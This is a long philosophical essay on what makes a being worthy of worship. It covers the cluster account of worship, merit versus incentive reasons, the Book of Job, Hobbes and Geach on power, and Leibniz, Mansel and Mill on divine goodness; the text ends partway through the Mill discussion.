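# What makes a being worthy of worship, and whether overwhelming power deserves reverence

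## What worship is and what it means to be worthy of it

To worship a being is to honour it as supremely above oneself, both in attitude and in acts that express that attitude, such as praise, prayer, kneeling or sacrifice. Jews, Christians and Muslims worship one God, while followers of other religions worship many gods, or spirits and ancestors. Philosophers of religion ask what could make a being worthy of worship, or worship-worthy, meaning that it merits worship. The ground of worship is whatever makes the being merit it, whether its power, its goodness or its having made us.

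Philosophers have written less about this old question than one might expect. Bayne and Nagasawa (2006), in *The grounds of worship*, complained that philosophers had said "remarkably little" about it. Segal and Lebens (2025), in *Worship*, still gave that neglect as a main reason for the research behind a book.

Several attitudes are easy to mistake for worship. Awe is a response to something vast or overwhelming, and it may involve no respect or approval, as when people live through an earthquake. Fear needs only danger, as when a hiker meets a bear. Admiration responds to an excellence, but it can be narrow and even grudging. A tennis player may admire the serve of an opponent she cannot stand. Respect can exist between equals, such as two barristers on opposite sides of a case. Submission does not require respect, since a prisoner may obey a guard he despises. Veneration is the hardest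 to distinguish from worship. A Catholic who lights a candle before a saint's statue honours someone she believes is far holier than herself but still a creature. Reverence is deep respect joined with humility before something greater than oneself. It is part of worship, but people can also feel it without worshipping anyone, as visitors to a war cemetery may.

### A cluster of attitudes

Bayne and Nagasawa doubt that anyone can define worship by breaking it down into simpler parts. They treat it as something of a cluster concept, meaning that typical cases share a set of features and it is hard to say which are essential. Some features are moral, since worshippers usually believe that the being they worship is morally better than they are. Others are emotional, and include awe, reverence and often love, together with the judgment that the being has some power the worshipper lacks, though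 not necessarily power over the worshipper. Worship also has an aesthetic side, which includes wonder and admiration. The last group of features concerns holiness. In Isaiah 6, a classic scene of worship, the seraphim around God's throne call him holy three times. A worshipper need not have the concept of holiness, just as a frightened child need not have the concept of the fearsome, but Bayne and Nagasawa think that she must at some level see the object of her worship as holy.

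The further a case is from this core, the less clear it is that the word "worship" applies. Devil worshippers, for example, presumably do not think the devil is morally superior to them, so either people can worship without the moral element or devil "worship" is worship in name only. Bayne and Nagasawa leave both possibilities open.

Tradition credits the Pythagoreans, an ancient Greek school, with worshipping numbers, though historians doubt this. A person can find numbers mysterious and beautiful, but it is hard to see how she could love one or admire its character. Bayne and Nagasawa suggest that only agents can be worshipped in the strict sense, and add that animists, who worship rocks and trees, regard them as agents of a kind. Some philosophers argue that worship involves addressing its object, so it makes no sense to worship an impersonal god, which could never acknowledge the address.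 In *Personal and non-personal worship*, Cockayne replies that this concept of worship excludes many obvious examples, and that talking to an impersonal god may be less confused than it sounds.

If the cluster account is right, nobody can settle what deserves worship from the meaning of the word. Someone who worships sheer power, with no thought of goodness, may be terribly mistaken about what merits worship without misunderstanding the word.

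### Attitude or act

The cluster account puts the attitude first, but ordinary usage also covers conduct. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Worship* defines the term to include both the reverence and love felt towards God and the activity that expresses them. The most common biblical Hebrew term for worship, which occurs 86 times, means "to prostrate oneself". This is a bodily act, and in Genesis Jacob does it seven times before his brother Esau.

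Some philosophers therefore begin with the ritual. They hold that bowing is itself worship, and that a lifetime of it produces the proper attitude. On this view, a parishioner whose mind wanders during the service is still worshipping, and may one day come to mean it. But an actor can kneel to a plaster idol without worshipping it, so the movement alone is not enough. The example doesn't refute the more modest claim that rituals train attitudes as well as display them, and a good account of worship should probably keep that claim.

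*The Metaethics of Worship* (Salinger, 2025) separates a constitutive question, what worship is, from a normative one, what standards govern it, and argues that the answer to the second depends on whether worship is mainly an attitude or mainly an action. People can kneel at will, so a law or a promise can require them to kneel. They cannot admire at will, or not in the same way, and the natural question about admiration is whether its object deserves it. A duty to worship is therefore easiest to understand when worship means the act, while a being's worthiness makes the most sense when worship means the attitude.

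### Merit and incentive

Philosophers call an attitude fitting when its object is worthy of it, which is how Howard's entry *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the term. For example, fear is a fitting response to something dangerous, and admiration is a fitting response to something admirable. Calling a being worthy of worship means that worship is a fitting response to it.

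It is easy to confuse a being's merit with other reasons to admire it. Suppose a demon will torture you unless you admire it. You now have a very strong reason to admire the demon, but the threat plainly hasn't made it admirable. The threat gives you an incentive reason, which is a reason to have an attitude because having it benefits you. Philosophers usually call this a reason of the wrong kind, because it doesn't show anything about the merits of the object.

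The case comes from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, who adapted it from a puzzle of Roger Crisp's. In Crisp's version, the demon will hurt you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. There one can say that the reason comes from the preference, which would save you pain, and not from the mud. Derek Parfit had drawn a general distinction between reasons that come from an attitude's object and reasons that come from having the attitude. This distinction is not enough to identify the reasons that bear on merit, because a reason can come from the object and still be of the wrong kind. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen changed the example to show this. Their demon demands admiration for itself, so its readiness to punish you is a feature of the thing you would be admiring. Similarly, that a god will punish those who refuse to worship is a fact about the god, but it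 does not follow that the fact makes the god worthy of worship. The same is true if the god offers a reward instead of a threat.

Some philosophers, including Parfit and Allan Gibbard, deny that the demon's threat to punish you for not admiring it gives you a reason to admire it. They think it gives you a reason to *want* to admire the demon, or to make yourself admire it if you can. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen disagree, because the demon punishes the lack of admiration itself, so merely wanting to admire it would not spare you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that many philosophers find it implausible to deny that the threat gives you a reason for admiration. The dispute hardly matters for worship, since both sides agree that the threat does not make the demon more admirable.

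It is harder to say in general what separates the two kinds of reason. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's favourite proposal is that a reason of the right kind both justifies the attitude and is part of it, as the feature one admires the thing for. A soldier's courage passes, because courage is what we admire her for. The demon's threat normally fails, because a frightened victim who managed to admire the demon would have to admire it for something else. They concede that the proposal fails in special cases, and they are unsure whether the problem has a solution. Others take fittingness as basic and say that reasons of the right kind are those that contribute to it, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find uninformative. Even so, it is useful to ask, of any supposed reason to worship a being, what one would be worshipping that being for.

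A person can also have a practical reason to avoid an attitude that its object merits. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson describe a rich, generous and touchy friend who will stop giving you things if he suspects you of envy. This gives you a good reason not to envy him, but his possessions are still enviable. Similarly, if worship made people fanatical or servile, that would be a reason to avoid it, but it would not by itself show that the being they worshipped was unworthy.

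### Permissible, fitting, reasonable, obligatory

The statement that people "should" worship God can mean four different things. The weakest claim is that worship is permissible, meaning that it is not wrong. Harmless devotion to the number seven might be permissible, even though the number does not merit it. A second claim is that worship is fitting, meaning that the being merits it. A third is that worship is reasonable, meaning that the worshipper has good enough grounds for it. These grounds may depend on her evidence, so someone deceived by a clever impostor may reasonably worship a being that does not deserve it. The strongest claim is that worship is obligatory, meaning that those who withhold it fail in a duty.

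Bayne and Nagasawa state two theses about worshipping God. The reasonableness thesis is that, necessarily, it is reasonable for us to worship God. The obligation thesis is that, necessarily, we are obliged to. They grant the reasonableness thesis for the sake of argument and challenge the obligation thesis. James Rachels, who thought of worship as the acceptance of a role, rejected the reasonableness thesis.

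Bayne and Nagasawa use Michelangelo's *David* as an example. A visitor to Florence can agree that it is reasonable to admire the statue and still decline to admire it. She may be missing something, but she has broken no duty. It seems that a thing can be worthy of admiration, love, respect or awe without every creature capable of the response owing it. Bayne and Nagasawa see nothing in the concept of worship that would make it an exception. A theist who thinks we are obliged to worship God must therefore argue for that separately, because showing that God is magnificent does not establish it.

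In this example, "reasonable" is very close in meaning to "fitting". The two differ elsewhere in the same paper, where Bayne and Nagasawa allow that a person who reasonably believes that she owes God her existence, and that existing has benefited her, may reasonably worship him even if existence turns out to be no benefit. The relation between fittingness and duty is also unclear. In the notes to his encyclopedia entry, Howard (2023) records a dispute over whether fittingness belongs in the same category as permission and requirement. Selim Berker argues that it belongs in a separate one. If he is right, moving from "God merits worship" to "we must worship God" takes more argument than it seems to.

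Many theists want the stronger thesis that we have a duty to worship God. Bayne and Nagasawa quote Richard Swinburne and Thomas Morris, who both describe worship as a duty, and point out that believers who identify sin with the failure to worship seem to need such a duty. In *The Problem of Worship*, Aikin (2010) counts the obligation to worship among the views that make up theism, along with the views that God exists and created the world, and remarks that people often overlook it.

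### Whether only one being may be worshipped

Monotheists commonly add that worship belongs to God alone, a claim Bayne and Nagasawa call the uniqueness thesis. Its scriptural basis is the jealous God of Exodus. The John Templeton Foundation's *Does Worship Make a Good Life* quotes Thomas Aquinas's rationale for it, that God is due a special honour because he infinitely surpasses all things.

In practice, many theists venerate saints and angels, and people say that children worship their older brothers and that fans worship singers. A defender of the thesis can reply that these attitudes differ from worship in kind, but she then has to say what the difference is, and Bayne and Nagasawa had seen no satisfactory answer. Or she can allow that worship comes in degrees and insist only that lesser worship stay subordinate to the worship of God. Bayne and Nagasawa expect most theists to dislike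 this weaker thesis, because theists tend to think that any worship given to a saint takes something away from God.

Oppy, in *Gods*, doubts that monotheism makes it improper to worship anything other than God. Ancient polytheists thought it proper to worship heroes and demigods, who were not gods, and it is unclear why a monotheist could not do the same. A believer may hold that God has forbidden it, but then it is improper because of God's prohibition rather than because there is only one god.

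Burling gives the most detailed defence in *The Reference of "God" Revisited*. He suggests that worship goes to the best in some domain, so a child can worship the best of the older boys at school, but only God is worthy of worship without qualification. Being the best is not enough, because in a world of wretched or evil beings even the best would not deserve worship. To show that there can be only one worthy being, Burling imagines Tamm, a prophet of the god Baal. In one story, Tamm learns that Yahweh is greater than Baal and worships Yahweh instead, and we think well of him for it. In another, he learns that Zeus is exactly as excellent as Baal, and switching to Zeus or worshipping both seems idolatrous. Burling concludes that idolatry is wrong because it treats the object of worship as replaceable. He rules out disloyalty as the explanation because Tamm was blameless when he left Baal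 for Yahweh.

The argument is ingenious but has a gap. A much stronger claim often overrides a loyalty when an equal one would not. A doctor may break a lunch appointment to save a life, but not to have lunch with someone else. The same could be true of Tamm's duty to Baal, in which case ordinary disloyalty would explain both stories. Burling himself calls the uniqueness thesis controversial, but it matters because a monotheist who accepts it must reject any ground of worship that two beings could share.

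### "God" as a title

Many theists use "God" more as a title, like "King" or "Champion", than as a name, like "Moses". Moser (2013), in *The Severity of God*, treats it as a title that only a being worthy of worship can hold, and concludes that a ruler who merely dominated everyone else would not qualify. Moser counts it as an advantage that a title can be vacant, because atheists and believers can then argue about whether anyone holds it without assuming the answer.

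Burling turns the idea into a theory of meaning, on which "God" refers to "the being that is worthy of our worship". He argues that this explains how small children can use the word competently with almost no theology, since they learn about praise very early. It also explains how Jews, Christians and Muslims can disagree deeply about what God is like and still be talking about the same being. The theory can also account for a grieving believer who says that God does not deserve worship. She is using the title "God" as if it were a name, as one might say that the Champion lost this year's tournament.

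The comparison also helps explain the word "necessarily" in the two theses. Necessarily, whoever is champion has won, but the woman who is champion might have lost. Bayne and Nagasawa think most theists believe that nothing could hold the title of God without being worthy of worship, and also that the being who holds it could never have been unworthy.

If a being must be worthy of worship to be God, then an argument that nothing is worthy of worship is also an argument that God does not exist. Bayne and Nagasawa sketch an argument of this type from the obligation thesis. They find no convincing ground for a duty to worship, and they suggest that theists who make this duty part of the concept of God should be worried. A theist can reply that the ground exists but is hidden from us. This reply is weak to the extent that we would expect to be able to find the basis of such an important duty.

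Oppy rejects the premise that "God" is a title, noting that we can speak of "Bishop Gregory" but never of "God Gregory". On his account, a god is a supernatural being or force that has power over the natural world and is not under the power of any higher category of beings, and God is the only god, if there is exactly one. He describes Zoroastrians as believing in a good god and a bad one, and worshipping only the good one. The phrase "bad god" sounds to most people like perfectly good English.

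If an almighty and cruel creator existed, Moser would say that there is a creator but no God, and Oppy would say that there is a God whom nobody ought to worship. *Worship and the problems of human evil and suffering* (2025) raises a similar possibility, that contempt might be a more fitting response than worship to a being who could relieve the world's misery but does not. Whether the cruel creator is called God does not affect what anyone owes it, but it does affect what theists stand to lose, because on the title view they cannot show that there is a God without showing that he is worthy of worship.

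Philosophers give four main answers to what could make a being worthy of worship. The first is that supreme power is reason enough to worship whoever has it. The second is that only a good being deserves worship, even if others are more powerful. The third is that God is worthy because he created us, or because of his unsurpassed greatness or his holiness. The fourth, which Rachels defended, is that no being could be worthy, because worship means giving up one's moral autonomy, which is acting on moral judgments one can endorse on reflection rather than on another's say-so.

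## The view that supreme power is reason enough to worship

Perhaps the most famous display of divine power in literature comes in the Book of Job, a part of the Hebrew Bible that probably dates from the sixth or fifth century BCE. Job is a rich and blameless man. One of God's courtiers, called "the satan" (the accuser) in the Hebrew text, suggests that Job is pious only because God rewards him for it, and God allows the courtier to test this. Job loses his livestock, his ten children and his health. His friends tell him he must have sinned, because God does not punish the innocent. Job knows he has done nothing to deserve his suffering. He accuses God of destroying the blameless along with the wicked, and demands an answer.

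In the Book of Job, God answers Job out of a whirlwind. He asks where Job was when he laid the foundations of the earth, and whether Job can bind the Pleiades, send out lightning or hunt prey for the lioness. He never mentions Job's suffering. Job replies that he is of small account and puts his hand over his mouth. In a second speech, God asks whether Job has an arm like his, then mostly describes Behemoth and Leviathan, two enormous beasts that no human could master and that God controls with ease. Job then repents in dust and ashes, in the usual translations.

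### Two readings of the whirlwind speech

*God's Answer to Job* (Morriston, 1996) describes readers who take the main point of God's reply to Job to be that God is automatically in the right because he is supremely powerful. Morriston finds two other themes in the reply besides power, God's knowledge and the beauty of creation. But the power reading explains why God gives no reason for what happened to Job, accuses him of no sin that would justify it, and promises him nothing.

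Reading God's speech to Job as an appeal to power has two difficulties. First, Job never doubted God's power, as Morriston notes, and earlier in the book it is part of what makes his case seem hopeless to him, so he would learn nothing new from the speech. Second, Harvey (2022), in *Questions on the Book of Job*, takes God to be asking who Job is to argue with him, which attacks Job rather than answering his complaint. Harvey points out that Job had already used the same inequality to reach the opposite conclusion, that it is unfair for an almighty God to put such a feeble creature on trial. The difference in power does not by itself settle which of them ought to be silent.

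In *The Meanings of the Book of Job*, Fox (2018) denies that God is trying to frighten Job into submission. Job had feared that God would crush him, but God invites him to a debate and pauses to let him reply. Fox thinks that God asks questions as a teacher does, and that Job can answer most of them. When God asks who measured out the earth, for example, Job knows that God did. The answers describe a well-tended world, in which God swaddles the sea in fog like a baby and provides for the young ravens. On this reading, God's power matters because of what he does with it. Fox adds that God cannot deny having wronged Job, and he interprets the doubling of Job's former wealth at the end of the book as reparations.

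If God's power were enough to make his actions right, he would owe no reparations, so if Fox is correct about the ending, the book as a whole does not support the power reading. Fox's reading of the speech as kindly is harder to accept. Morriston observes that many of the animals God describes are predators and that what is good for them is bad for their prey, and Job might reasonably conclude that he is one of the prey.

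Readers also disagree about Job's surrender. Carl Jung, in *Answer to Job*, sees a man who is still terrified and gives the only reasonable answer to someone so powerful and so easily provoked. On this reading Job is prudent, but it is not clear that he is worshipping. Fox compares Job's words to a military salute, which affirms a hierarchy whatever the soldier feels. In Edward Greenstein's translation, Job doesn't surrender. Bookforum's *I'm Fed Up!* explains that Greenstein argues the verb usually translated as "I despise myself" means "I am fed up", and that Job remains defiant to the end.

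### Hobbes on irresistible power

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher best known for defending absolute government, used the story of Job to argue that God's power gives him the right to make people suffer. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he asks by what right God gives good fortune to some people and misery to others. He thinks God settled the question in Job's case. God affirmed Job's innocence, rebuked the friends for saying he must have sinned, and justified Job's suffering by pointing to divine power.

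The argument starts from Hobbes's picture of life without government, in which everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. This right is only a liberty, meaning that a person who tries to rule the others does no wrong, but the others have no duty to let him. Nobody is strong enough to enforce the right, and people who all claim it endanger one another. They therefore give it up for safety and agree to set up a sovereign who will rule and defend them.

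Hobbes then supposes that one man had been irresistibly strong. This man would have had no reason to give up his right, because he could have defended himself and everyone else by his own power. Hobbes concludes that dominion over people belongs naturally to anyone whose power is irresistible. He reasons that God, whose power is irresistible, therefore has the right to rule us and to make us suffer as he pleases, "not as Creator and gracious, but as omnipotent".

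Hobbes explicitly denies that God's right comes from the gratitude we owe him for creating us. This makes sense because Hobbes needs a right that covers undeserved suffering, and a benefactor does not usually acquire a right to hurt the people he has helped. Hobbes adds that God afflicts animals, which cannot sin, so affliction does not have to be a punishment.

In Hobbes's argument, everyone began with the same right to rule, and God's power explains why he, unlike everyone else, never had a reason to give it up. The power does not create the right, so the argument is subtler than the claim that might makes right. But if the right is only a liberty, then God does no wrong in ruling us, and it does not yet follow that we have a duty to obey. Nicholls, in *Images of God and the State*, finds the further step Hobbes needs elsewhere in his works, where our obligation to obey comes from recognising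 our own weakness. Such a duty is hard to distinguish from prudence. Leibniz's complaint that Hobbes had turned God into a tyrant belongs with the case for goodness as the ground of worship.

### Honour and its signs

Hobbes uses "worship" more narrowly than most philosophers of religion do now, to mean only the outward signs of honour, such as prayers, thanks and sacrifices. He counts obedience to God's laws as the greatest worship of all. Honour itself is an inner opinion of another's power and goodness, so to honour God is to think as highly as possible of both. Hobbes says that honour gives rise to love, which responds to goodness, and to hope and fear, which respond to power. In outward worship, we likewise praise God for his goodness, and magnify and bless him for his power and the happiness that results from it.

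So Hobbes does not think we should honour God for his power alone, although he rests God's right to rule us entirely on it. But he also thinks we can learn hardly anything about God's nature through natural reason. When we call God good or just, we are showing how much we admire him and how ready we are to obey, more than describing him. A subject may likewise praise a king's wisdom without first checking whether he is wise. If calling God good is itself an act of homage, his goodness can hardly serve as an independent test of whether he deserves the honour.

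Hobbes also explains why people worship. He connects the word with the Latin *cultus*, which covers both a farmer's labour on his land and a courtier's efforts to win favour from someone he cannot force. Among human beings, he says, the purpose of worship is power, since a man whom others worship looks powerful and people obey him more readily. God, in Hobbes's view, gains nothing from our worship. We owe it to him as a duty, and we follow the same rules of honour that reason prescribes to the weak in dealing with the strong, "in hope of benefit, for fear of damage, or in thankfulness" for past favours. Hope of benefit and fear of damage are incentive reasons, and they would apply equally to the demon who demands admiration.

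Hobbes's account does contain one claim about merit, which is that supreme power merits recognition as supreme. To honour someone's power is to have a high opinion of it, and if the power really is irresistible, the highest possible opinion is correct. It is less clear that recognising power in this way amounts to worship.

### Geach's defence of power-worship

The British philosopher Peter Geach defends this view in *The Moral Law and the Law of God* (1969). He is replying to an argument, dating back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, that God's commands can make no difference to morality because a good God would command only what was already right. Geach grants that we can know some things are bad, such as lying, without knowing anything about God, and that we would rightly distrust a revelation from a god who lied. But he thinks we need God's law to see why certain acts are wrong even when they would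 prevent a disaster.

Someone may then ask why she should obey God's law. Geach calls the question insane, because defying an almighty God is insane. He compares such defiance to cheating a man who holds the mortgage on your whole business and knows exactly what you are doing. He also borrows Isaiah's image of an axe that tries to cut the hand wielding it. His third example is Nebuchadnezzar, the boastful king in the Book of Daniel who loses his reason and recovers it when he acknowledges God. According to Geach, the king had to learn that a blasphemer needs God's favour even to stay sane long enough to finish his sentence.

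The three comparisons differ in strength. The cheating debtor is only sure to lose. The axe has no movement of its own to use against the hand, and the blasphemer is in much the same position, since he relies on God for the thoughts he uses to defy him. Geach thinks that a person who sees this cannot coherently regard herself as God's opponent.

Geach expects other philosophers to call this power-worship, and he accepts the label. He says that worshipping the supreme power is quite different from cringing before earthly powers, and even rules out such cringing. He argues that a tyrant may threaten all kinds of suffering, but people can suffer only at God's hands. Anyone who fully understands this will fear God in a way that destroys every earthly fear. Geach mentions Eleazar, the old scribe in Second Maccabees who accepts martyrdom rather than break God's law, saying that he could not escape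 the Almighty alive or dead. After death Eleazar expects only Sheol, the shadowy underworld of the Hebrew Bible, so he is not dying for a reward in heaven.

This may be the most attractive part of the case. People usually object to power-worship because they imagine a flatterer who attaches himself to whoever is winning, and Eleazar is the opposite. Geach also sees freedom from earthly fear as more than another benefit of worship, and so more than another incentive reason. He thinks that the person who cringes before a tyrant is mistaken about where the tyrant's power comes from.

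The liberation is not automatic, however, since Hobbes also believed in God's irresistible power and was far more deferential to governments. Nicholls quotes his description of kings as "vice-gods". In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes lets the sovereign decide which words and gestures count as public worship, within limits set by the natural signs of honour and contempt. If all power comes from God, one person may conclude that the tyrant is nothing, and another that the tyrant is God's deputy. Geach's conclusion therefore requires him to hold that God can permit a tyrant to rule without transferring any of God's claims to the tyrant.

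### Why Zeus does not qualify

Geach limits his argument by saying that it made sense for Prometheus to defy Zeus, because Zeus had not made Prometheus and had only limited power over him. In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire for human beings, and Zeus has him chained to a rock. Zeus is immensely stronger, but in *Prometheus Bound*, the tragedy traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, Prometheus knows which marriage would cost Zeus his throne and refuses to tell him. Prometheus has something to bargain with and does not owe his mind to Zeus, so his defiance, though it may be reckless, is not like the axe attacking the hand that wields it.

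In his 1973 paper *Omnipotence*, Geach distinguishes more fully between being almighty, which means having power over all things, and being omnipotent, which means being able to do everything. He argues that Christians need to believe only that God is almighty, since they must also believe that God cannot break his word. An almighty God is more than the strongest being. No creature can compete with him "even unsuccessfully", because its power comes from God and lasts only as long as God wills.

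Prometheus does compete with Zeus, and loses. A small country that resists an empire also competes and will probably lose, but its soldiers do not get their strength from the empire. If the empire were a thousand times stronger, resistance would be more hopeless but still coherent. Geach's argument therefore applies only to a being that made us, keeps us in existence and has power over everything that could happen to us, and not to every being that is far stronger than we are.

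The fact that a god made us would not by itself make it senseless to defy him. If he made the world and then lost control of it, his creatures could defy him as sensibly as grown children defy their parents. Defiance is senseless in Geach's examples because the creature's dependence continues during the act. Geach's use of creation therefore differs from an appeal to gratitude. He agrees with Hobbes that gratitude for God's benefits would not justify unreserved obedience without the fear of God's irresistible power.

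But Hobbes and Geach set different limits. Hobbes's argument would apply to any being with irresistible power, even a human, whether or not it had made anyone. He thought no human had such power, which is why earthly rulers need their subjects' consent. Geach's test is stricter, and Zeus fails it in two ways.

Geach admits that if all our power comes from God, it is hard to see how anyone manages to sin. He calls it "a sort of miracle or mystery" that the wicked can use God's creation against God's commands for a time, and he attributes it to a mercy they have no right to count on. So defiance is possible, but in the end it cannot secure any good or avoid any evil.

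### Whether the folly of defiance shows more than prudence

If Geach is right that defying God is insane, it seems to follow only that we should not defy him. A debtor who stops trying to cheat his lender is acting sensibly, but he may still think the lender is a scoundrel. Jung's Job submits for excellent reasons, without voicing his moral opinions. The argument seems to leave a gap between not fighting God and obeying him willingly, and a wider one between obeying him and honouring him.

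Geach does not discuss the objection in quite this form, but his essay suggests an answer. He holds that the only rational reply to "Why shouldn't I?" is to point to something the questioner wants and cannot get if she goes ahead. Many modern philosophers would appeal instead to a sense of duty, independent of what she wants. Geach thinks this sense is only the effect of training, and that a totalitarian government can train people to feel that almost anything is their duty. His example is a young Nazi who goes on machine-gunning refugees while he bleeds to death. On this view, calling submission to God "merely" prudent is no criticism, because there is no higher kind of practical reason.

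Geach would probably add that prudence covers more than self-preservation. He follows Philippa Foot, an English philosopher who revived Aristotle's approach to ethics, in arguing that we need the virtues to live well, and that nobody could rationally choose to lack them, just as nobody could rationally choose to be blind. An appeal to what someone wants can therefore be an appeal to her desire for a good life, including her desire to be courageous or honest.

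This is a serious reply about actions. If Geach is right about practical reasons, anyone who asks why she should kneel or obey has to accept an answer in terms of what she wants. But worship is also an attitude, and we can ask whether its object merits it. Geach's thesis about "Why shouldn't I?" doesn't cover that question. It would be implausible if extended that far, because we could then no longer say what is wrong with admiring the demon.

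His argument does show that some attitudes towards an almighty maker are fitting and not just useful. Fear is fitting because nothing could be more dangerous to defy. Humility is fitting because a person who thinks her strength and intelligence are independent of God would be wrong. But reverence also includes deep respect, and the examples of the mortgage and the axe give us no reason for that, since they would apply equally to an almighty maker who despised us.

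Geach claims that the fear he means is "not merely servile". Servile fear prevents a forbidden act but leaves the wish to do it and get away with it, whereas proper fear of God removes the wish as well. It is doubtful that knowledge of God's power could do this by itself. People often wish for things they know are impossible, and a prisoner who knows he will never escape may still wish he could. To lose the wish, he would have to stop seeing anything desirable in escape, and knowing that the walls are too high to climb cannot change what he finds desirable. Geach may not have thought that power was enough. He says that the fear of God is only the beginning of wisdom, and that serving God with the love of a child depends on a gift of the Spirit, which is beyond what we can know of God by nature.

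## The view that only a good being deserves worship

If power alone gives us no reason to respect a being, the obvious missing quality is goodness. Many philosophers have held that a being must be good to deserve worship, however strong it is. The argument for this view often starts from a question in Plato.

### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates is facing a charge of impiety when he meets Euthyphro, a self-declared religious expert, outside a court in Athens. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for letting a labourer die. He is certain that this is pious, so Socrates asks him what piety is. After some failed attempts, Euthyphro says that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

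Socrates and Euthyphro could agree that the gods love all pious things and nothing else. The question is whether the gods love these things because they are pious, or whether they are pious because the gods love them. If the gods love pious acts because they are pious, the gods are responding to some quality in those acts. If the acts are pious only because the gods love them, the gods were not responding to piety, and it is unclear why they love these acts and not others. Euthyphro chooses the first answer. Socrates concludes that being loved by the gods is something that happens to pious acts, and that Euthyphro has not explained what makes them pious.

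Later philosophers asked the same question about justice and the will of a single God. This version matters directly to worship because people who worship God usually praise him for being just.

### Leibniz and the tyrant's motto

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz discusses this version of the question in *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice*, an unfinished essay from about 1703. Celi Hirata, who translated the essay into Portuguese as *Meditação sobre a noção comum de justiça* (2024), identifies Hobbes as its main target.

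Leibniz says everyone agrees that whatever God wills is good and just, but people disagree about whether it is just because God wills it or God wills it because it is just. The first view is called voluntarism, and Leibniz thinks it destroys God's justice. If calling God's act just adds nothing to saying that God did it, he asks, why should we praise God for it? We would have to say the same about anything else he might have done.

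Leibniz adds that "let my will stand as the reason" is the motto of a tyrant. The line comes from a satire by the Roman poet Juvenal, in which a wife orders her husband to crucify a slave. When the husband asks what the slave has done, she answers that her will is reason enough. Leibniz's point is that a ruler who answers this way has refused to give a justification.

Leibniz's third complaint is that voluntarism makes it hard to tell God from the devil. If an invisible, intelligent and enormously powerful being ruled the world and did enormous harm, Leibniz says, it would still be evil even if it could force us to honour it. He compares such honour to that of peoples who honour harmful gods in the hope that the gods will do less harm. Like the victims of the demon who demands admiration, these people have only an incentive reason to honour their gods.

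The core of the argument can be set out in numbered steps:

1. A being is worthy of worship only if it deserves praise for the justice of what it does.
2. A being deserves praise for the justice of an act only if calling the act just adds something to saying that the being willed it.
3. If a being's will is all that makes its acts just, then calling them just adds nothing to saying that the being willed them.
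4. Therefore, a being whose will is all that makes its acts just is not worthy of worship.

Someone who thinks that God's power makes everything he does right cannot easily reject the third premise, because it does little more than spell out that view. The second premise is also hard to deny, because praise that a being would get whatever it did is not praise for its justice. A defender of this view must therefore deny the first premise and say that a being can deserve worship for something other than justice, such as the magnificence of its power. That position is not absurd, since we praise a singer's voice without asking whether she is honest.

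The example of the devil is a problem for this reply, because if supreme power is enough to merit worship, then a supremely powerful devil merits it. Geach thinks that only our maker could have the right kind of power, but he faces the same difficulty if the devil made us. A follower of Hobbes may object that the word "devil" begs the question, since nothing an almighty being did could be unjust. But we can describe the being without moral words, as one that tortures children because it enjoys their screams. Few people would think that it merited worship, whatever they called it. Leibniz has no further argument against someone who thinks that it would, and it is hard to see what one could be.

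Leibniz also argues that power cannot be what makes an act just, because if it were, people would be just in proportion to their power. He gives the example of two rulers of Sicily, Dionysius and his son of the same name. The father kept his throne, but his subjects drove out the son, who was less cruel though more dissolute. Nobody thinks the father's actions were more just because he kept his throne. Leibniz believes that the most powerful being in the universe is perfectly just, but not because it is powerful.

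Leibniz had not always thought so. In a work of 1669 that Hirata quotes in her notes, the young Leibniz cited Hobbes and argued that the Almighty has a right to everything and that whatever he wills is therefore just. The older Leibniz thought that people who hold such views damage religion without noticing it. He says that those who believe God throws unbaptised infants into eternal fire have destroyed the love of God and left only fear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics*, he reasoned that if God created goodness by an act of will, then goodness is something God made rather than part of his nature, and we cannot love him for it.

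This does not refute every theory that bases our duties on God's commands. The American philosopher Robert Adams argued in 1973 that an act is wrong if it goes against the commands of a *loving* God. In his view, God's love does not depend on his commands, so we can praise him for it even if no act would be wrong without those commands. Adams's theory avoids the charge of tyranny because it gives up the claim that God's will alone determines right and wrong. It therefore supports Leibniz's view of worship, though not his view of duty.

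### Mansel and Mill on the meaning of "good"

Leibniz also insists that "just" must mean the same thing when applied to God as when applied to people. He thinks God's perfect justice differs from our imperfect justice only in degree. He compares justice with arithmetic. The differences between successive square numbers are the odd numbers: 4 is 3 more than 1, and 9 is 5 more than 4. We would laugh at someone who said that this worked differently for God and the angels. Leibniz thinks that anyone who says God's justice follows entirely different rules from ours is using one word for two things.

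H. L. Mansel, an Oxford philosopher and clergyman, points out in the preface to *The Limits of Religious Thought Examined in Eight Lectures* (1858) that the innocent suffer and the wicked prosper. He has no doubt that these facts are compatible with God's infinite goodness, though we do not know how. But he thinks they cannot be explained if human goodness is the "sole and sufficient type" of God's.

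Mansel gives his reasons in *Lecture VII*. Human morality takes the form of obligation, which in his view implies a superior with the authority to impose it, and God has no superior. The commandments against murder and theft also make sense only for creatures like us, who can die and own things. Similarly, people ought to forgive one another partly because they need forgiveness themselves and tend to exaggerate the wrongs done to them. Neither reason applies to God, so we cannot infer, as critics of the Christian doctrine of atonement had, that he ought to forgive sins freely.

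Mansel thought that God really is good, but that we cannot reliably use our own idea of goodness to judge what he would do. This was a claim about the limits of our knowledge, and it did not make Mansel a voluntarist. He thought it blasphemous to say that God had ever existed without goodness, and he allowed that some doctrines are so immoral that God cannot have revealed them.

John Stuart Mill attacked this position in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). Mansel had applied the Scottish philosopher Hamilton's theory of the limits of knowledge to religion. Ryan (1979), in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*, quotes Mill as calling the result a "profoundly immoral" view of religion, on which we have a duty to worship a being whose moral character we cannot know.

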